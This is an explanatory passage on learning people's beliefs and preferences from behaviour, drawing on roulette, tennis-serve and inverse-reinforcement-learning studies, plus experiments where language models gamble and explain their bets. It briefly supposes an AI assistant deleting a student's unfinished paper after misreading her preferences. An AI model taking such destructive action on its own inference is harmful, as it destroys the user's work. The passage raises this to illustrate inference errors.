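In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine developed an early method for learning a person's beliefs from tasks with a known goal. The algorithm searches for beliefs that would explain how she pursues that goal. It then infers what she wants in other tasks, on the assumption that her beliefs are the same there.

The roulette player from the last section bets $1 on red 90 per cent of the time after five blacks. A researcher could offer her a choice of two free tickets, the first paying $1 if the next spin is red and the second paying $1 with a stated chance. If she wants the dollar, and values it equally whatever the colour, she should take the ticket she thinks is more likely to win. If she switches to the second ticket when its stated chance passes 55 per cent, the algorithm assumes that she also puts the chance of red at 55 per cent when she bets,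 and infers that she gets 12 cents' worth of enjoyment from each bet.

This inference fails if her beliefs at the casino differ from her beliefs in the laboratory. She might put the chance of red at 61 per cent at a real wheel but at 50 per cent in a laboratory computer game. An algorithm that learned her beliefs from the computer game would infer 22 cents' worth of enjoyment when she gets none. The Tanzanian bettors described earlier were more optimistic about football bets than about draws from an urn at the same odds. If researchers had measured their beliefs with the urn and applied them to football, the extra optimism would have looked like a taste for football bets.

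Professional tennis is a setting outside the laboratory where the goal is fairly clear. Rawat and Rust explain that we can reasonably assign a server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, which makes it possible to estimate his beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, applied this idea to the choice of whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body.

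In game theory, a server who mixes these directions in equilibrium has the same chance of winning the game whichever one he picks. Otherwise he could do better by using the best direction more often. In match records, the directions were not equally good. Nadal won about 71 per cent of his service games against Djokovic, but the researchers estimate that he could have won about 92 per cent by always choosing the best direction, if Djokovic didn't adapt.

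Anderson and colleagues then looked for beliefs that would make the players' actual choices sensible. These beliefs are about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does. The estimates depended on how far ahead the researchers assumed players plan. The table shows how many games each server would expect to win if he held the estimated beliefs.

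| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Expected, if he plans one point at a time | Expected, if he plans the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 88.5% | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

If the algorithm assumes that a player plans the whole game, it usually has to attribute far too pessimistic beliefs to him to explain his serves. Across ten pairings of elite players, the model in which players plan one point at a time fitted best in four, the model in which they plan a single serve in three, and the model in which they plan the whole game in one. In the other two, a purely statistical description of the serves fitted better than any planning model. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players lose games mainly because they misjudge their own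 and their opponents' strengths, not because they fail to act on their beliefs.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that servers care only about winning. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database but assumes that players maximise perfectly and may enjoy some ways of winning more than others. The study examines how much risk a player takes with his serve. A risky serve is likelier to miss, but also likelier to win the point outright. Dupuy values a serve that lands in at

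f + βk,

where f is the chance of winning the point outright, k is the chance of winning it through a rally, and β is the value of a point won through a rally compared with one won outright.

The estimate of β was above 1 for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76. Dupuy concludes that most professionals give up some points because they like winning rallies. Without this preference, a player's expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would have been about $33,000 higher.

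But a player who cares only about winning could make the same choices if he overestimated his chances in a rally. Suppose a serve that lands in wins the point outright 30 per cent of the time and through a rally 40 per cent of the time. A player with a β of 1.1 values the serve at 0.30 + 1.1 × 0.40, or 0.74. A player who values every point he wins at 1 would give the serve the same value if he wrongly thought he would win through a rally 44 per cent of the time.

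Dupuy supports the enjoyment explanation with players' statements and evidence that top players spend about 90 per cent of their training time on rallies. However, a player who overestimated the importance of rallies would also practise them a lot. The two studies examine different decisions, so both could be right, but each study's answer depends partly on its assumptions about the players.

Players' stated plans can mislead too. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compared where college players said they were aiming with where their serves landed. Their stated targets were too aggressive, but their serves centred on safer spots, much closer to the players' best targets. Relying on the stated targets would have overestimated the players' mistakes.

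### A short list of possible errors

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to each combination of a person's possible preferences, beliefs and kinds of impatience. The algorithm then raises the probability of the combinations that best predict what the person does.

In one example, a woman takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have set out for noodles without knowing that the local noodle shop is closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she expected the noodle shop to be open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The algorithm keeps both possibilities because one walk isn't enough to choose between them.

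The method can also infer a preference that a person usually fails to act on. In another example, someone goes to the doughnut shop on two walks out of three. Because the algorithm allows for temptation, it still gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. This figure depends on the starting probabilities, and it rises if the algorithm assigns a lower probability to random mistakes.

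Suppose the list for the roulette player contains only two explanations, each with a starting probability of 50 per cent. Either she knows the odds and gets 27 cents' worth of enjoyment from betting on red after a run of blacks, or she gets no enjoyment and thinks red then has a 61 per cent chance. Both predict the same bets on red, so each would still have a probability of 50 per cent after a thousand bets.

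The algorithm therefore needs a choice that separates them, such as the earlier one between betting on black and passing after five blacks. She would pass 63 per cent of the time if she knew the odds, and 96 per cent of the time if she thought red was due. If she passes on five such occasions, the probability that she holds the false belief rises to

0.96<sup>5</sup> / (0.96<sup>5</sup> + 0.63<sup>5</sup>) = 89 per cent.

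But the true explanation may not be on the list. Perhaps she knows the odds, enjoys betting on a change of colour, and dislikes betting on a streak just as much. She would then also pass on black about 96 per cent of the time, and the algorithm would assign a higher and higher probability to a false belief that she doesn't hold.

### Learning the errors from data

People may make errors that nobody has thought to list, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn these errors with a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The network represents how a person turns goals into actions, and training adjusts it until its actions match the person's.

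This still requires assumptions, because many combinations of goals and errors can explain the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the researchers know the person's goals in some of those tasks or that the person's choices are nearly optimal. Without one of the last two assumptions, the network could infer the opposite of the person's goals, as in the earlier example of a gambler who wants to lose.

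Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated people moving around a grid. Some were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would go as planned, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to temptation. Learning these errors could give better estimates of what the simulated people wanted than assuming the wrong error. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this worsened the estimates far more than learning the errors improved them, even when the researchers gave the network the goals of some tasks. They conclude that algorithms should combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about human errors.

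To use this method on a gambler, researchers would need to see her play many games with different odds and stakes, including some in which she clearly wanted only the money. Her errors would also need to be similar in every game. If she expects streaks to end in roulette but continue in basketball, researchers using a network trained on her roulette bets would misread her basketball bets.

### The cost of assuming the wrong error

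Shah and colleagues warn that an algorithm's conclusions can be arbitrarily bad if it assumes the wrong kind of human error. They imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline despite giving up sleep to work on it. The student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that allows only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

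A similar mistake could lead an assistant to offer the roulette player the wrong help. If the algorithm allows for temptation but not for false beliefs, it will attribute her bets to an urge worth 27 cents. The assistant might then offer to lock her betting app, when showing her the odds might have been enough.

Correcting everyone for the same average error can also produce wrong estimates. Suppose the algorithm assumes that every player expects the colour to switch at the typical rate of 60 per cent. It would then estimate the player's belief about red at 56.8 per cent and her enjoyment at 8 cents. If she knows the odds, her enjoyment is worth 27 cents, so the algorithm greatly underestimates it. If she expects more switching than average, she may get no enjoyment.

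Some predictions are less sensitive to these errors. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new situations can be correct even when the data fit several combinations of beliefs and rewards. The roulette player's move to a European wheel is nearly such a case, because we would predict almost the same betting there whether she bets from enjoyment or from a false belief. But whether she would be better off if she stopped still depends on which explanation is right.

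In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, a drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at one level. An observer who knew an AI system's goal still couldn't predict which treatment the system would choose. Only 40 per cent of ordinary patients had that blood pressure. The range of the system's possible beliefs about the difference between the treatments had a width of twice the share of patients who didn't, which made it 1.2 out of a possible 2.

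If 95 per cent of ordinary patients had that blood pressure, the range would be only 0.1 wide, and the observer would have a much better chance of predicting the choice. Past behaviour is therefore most informative when the new situation resembles cases the system has often handled. The calculation also assumes that the system has accurate beliefs about how the treatments affect ordinary patients and always makes the choice it estimates to be best. A gambler who misjudges familiar games and chooses inconsistently would be harder to predict.

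### Language models as gamblers

Researchers have also had language models play gambling games. With a model, researchers can replay a game many times from the same starting point and control everything the model reads about it, which they can't do with people.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six models, most of them small. They have since extended the study, and the results below come from the version for the 2026 NeurIPS conference. Each model started with $100 and could play a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the bet 30 per cent of the time, so players lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. Each model played 1,600 games with fixed bets of $10 and 1,600 in which it chose how much to bet, from $5 to $100.

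| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt when it chose the bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% |

Larger bets explain only part of the difference. When LLaMA chose a bet once and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games. When it could choose again in every round, with the same $70 limit, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent, although its average bet was smaller. Lee and colleagues call such behaviour "addiction-like" because it matches clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses, but they don't claim that the models feel cravings.

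The models might have gambled because they misjudged the odds, so the researchers compared prompts that stated both the payout and the chance of winning with prompts that left out at least one. Among prompts with the same number of added instructions, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when both were stated. With three added instructions, it was 27.7 per cent when both were stated and 35.9 per cent otherwise. Many models therefore went bankrupt even when they had the numbers needed to see that the game was a losing one.

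A more explicit instruction had a larger effect. It said that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once would maximise expected value. With bets of up to $70, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini, from 15 per cent to zero for Gemma, and from 82 to 47 per cent for LLaMA. The instruction may have corrected a mistake, or it may have acted as a hint to stop.

Another game offered gambles that differed mainly in risk. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, a model could take a 10 per cent chance of nine times its stake, a 25 per cent chance of 3.6 times, or a 50 per cent chance of 1.8 times, or it could leave. All three gambles lost 10 per cent of the stake on average. When prompts asked the model to set itself a target, the share of choices going to the riskiest gamble rose from 26–32 per cent to 38–42 per cent across the six models.

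A growing taste for risk could explain this, but so could a target. Suppose a player has $10 and cares only about reaching $90. The riskiest gamble gives her a 10 per cent chance of getting there with one bet. If she keeps staking everything on the safest of the three gambles, she needs four wins in a row, and her chance is about 6 per cent. The riskiest gamble is therefore the better choice, whether or not she likes risk in other situations.

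### What the size of a bet can show

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to gamble as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each persona played 50 sessions on each of three slot machines, with up to 50 rounds per session. The chance of winning was 50 per cent on the first machine and 35 per cent on the second. On the third, it started at 40 per cent and rose after each loss. A win paid twice the bet on all three machines, and the model wasn't told the odds.

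| Persona | Starting money | Instruction | Average rounds per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Grow steadily while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve your finances | 37.4 |

The rich persona usually stopped without betting. The poor persona bet an average of 13.5 per cent of its starting money per round, compared with 4.5 per cent for the middle-income one. Dubedy connects this to prospect theory, in which people seek risk when they are behind. But the prompts told the rich persona to avoid risk and the poor one to take it, so the bets may just show that the model followed instructions. Dubedy also acknowledges that the model may have been reproducing stereotypes about rich and poor people.

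The model may have played for longer because it expected to gain. The reward it reported expecting averaged +2.55 when it played and −9.58 when it stopped. A risk-neutral player with these expectations would have made the same decisions, so playing for longer isn't enough to show a taste for risk.

The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses, which Dubedy considers consistent with the hot-hand fallacy. However, the model wasn't told which machine it was playing, so its results were evidence about its odds. Suppose a player thinks her machine is equally likely to pay out 50 or 35 per cent of the time. Her estimated chance of winning starts at 42.5 per cent, and should rise to 45.1 per cent after two wins or fall to 40.6 per cent after two losses. She might therefore bet more after wins without believing in a hot hand. She might also bet more because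 she has more money, or because she minds losing her winnings less than losing the money she started with.

Loss chasing is hard to measure for similar reasons. In the study by Lee and colleagues, models that could choose their bets raised the share of their money they bet by an average of 58 per cent after a single loss, compared with 10 per cent when bets were fixed. Some increase is automatic, because a player who loses $10 out of $100 and bets $10 again is betting a larger share of what is left. The average also counts every decrease as zero, so a model that raised its share by 20 per cent half the time and cut it by 20 per cent the other half would show an average increase of 10 per cent.

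Even if a model really does bet more after a loss, it might do so because it estimates that a win has become more likely, because its goal is to recover its losses, or because it has set a target. A researcher will attribute the increase to a taste for risk if they assume that the model estimates the odds correctly, and to a false belief if they assume that its only goal is money.

### What the written reasons can show

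Language models often explain their bets, and these explanations might reveal what they believe. Lee and colleagues searched them for words associated with gambling errors. When the models could choose their bets, words about recovering losses became more common in five of the six. Words about patterns became more common in four models but less common in Gemini and LLaMA, the two that went bankrupt most often. If the models' words reflected their beliefs, a belief in patterns seems unlikely to explain why those two did so badly.

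A word search can also misclassify what a model writes. In one explanation that the researchers list as an example of recovering losses, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that "we might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", but then added that doing so could use up its money. Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote that three losses in a row suggested a "potential cold streak", although its prompt had stated the chance of winning. The phrase could be a prediction of more losses or just a common way to describe several losses in a row. Some prompts also included the model's number of consecutive losses, so a model that mentioned a streak may have been repeating its prompt.

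Dubedy found signs that GPT-4.1's descriptions of its emotion and strategy may come after the decision. In 302 rounds where the poor persona played the machine with a 35 per cent chance of winning, the model described its emotion as cautious and its strategy as risk-seeking. Dubedy suggests that it first chose a strategy to suit the persona and then added a plausible emotion. The labels don't have to conflict, since a person can take risks cautiously, but they show why a label is weak evidence about what caused a bet.

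If a language model writes its reason before its bet, the reason can still affect the bet, because the model generates each word from the text before it. Researchers could test this by changing the reason, for example by removing a claim that a win is due, and checking whether the model bets a different amount.

Lee and colleagues ran a related test on the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma. They found a pattern that distinguished bold bets from cautious ones, and adding it made the models bet more. Another pattern helped predict how aggressively a model would bet, but adding it had no effect on the bet. The pattern that did change the bets may have done so by altering the model's estimate of its chances, its willingness to take risks, or something else.

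A choice between two free tickets could separate the model's estimate of the odds from its willingness to take risks. After a losing streak, a researcher could offer the model either a ticket that pays $1 if a spin of the slot machine wins or one that pays $1 with a stated 40 per cent chance. If the model's goal is to win the dollar and it takes the slot-machine ticket, it is acting as though the chance of a winning spin is above 40 per cent. The researcher could then replay the same losing streak with the machine's true odds in the prompt and see whether the choice changes.
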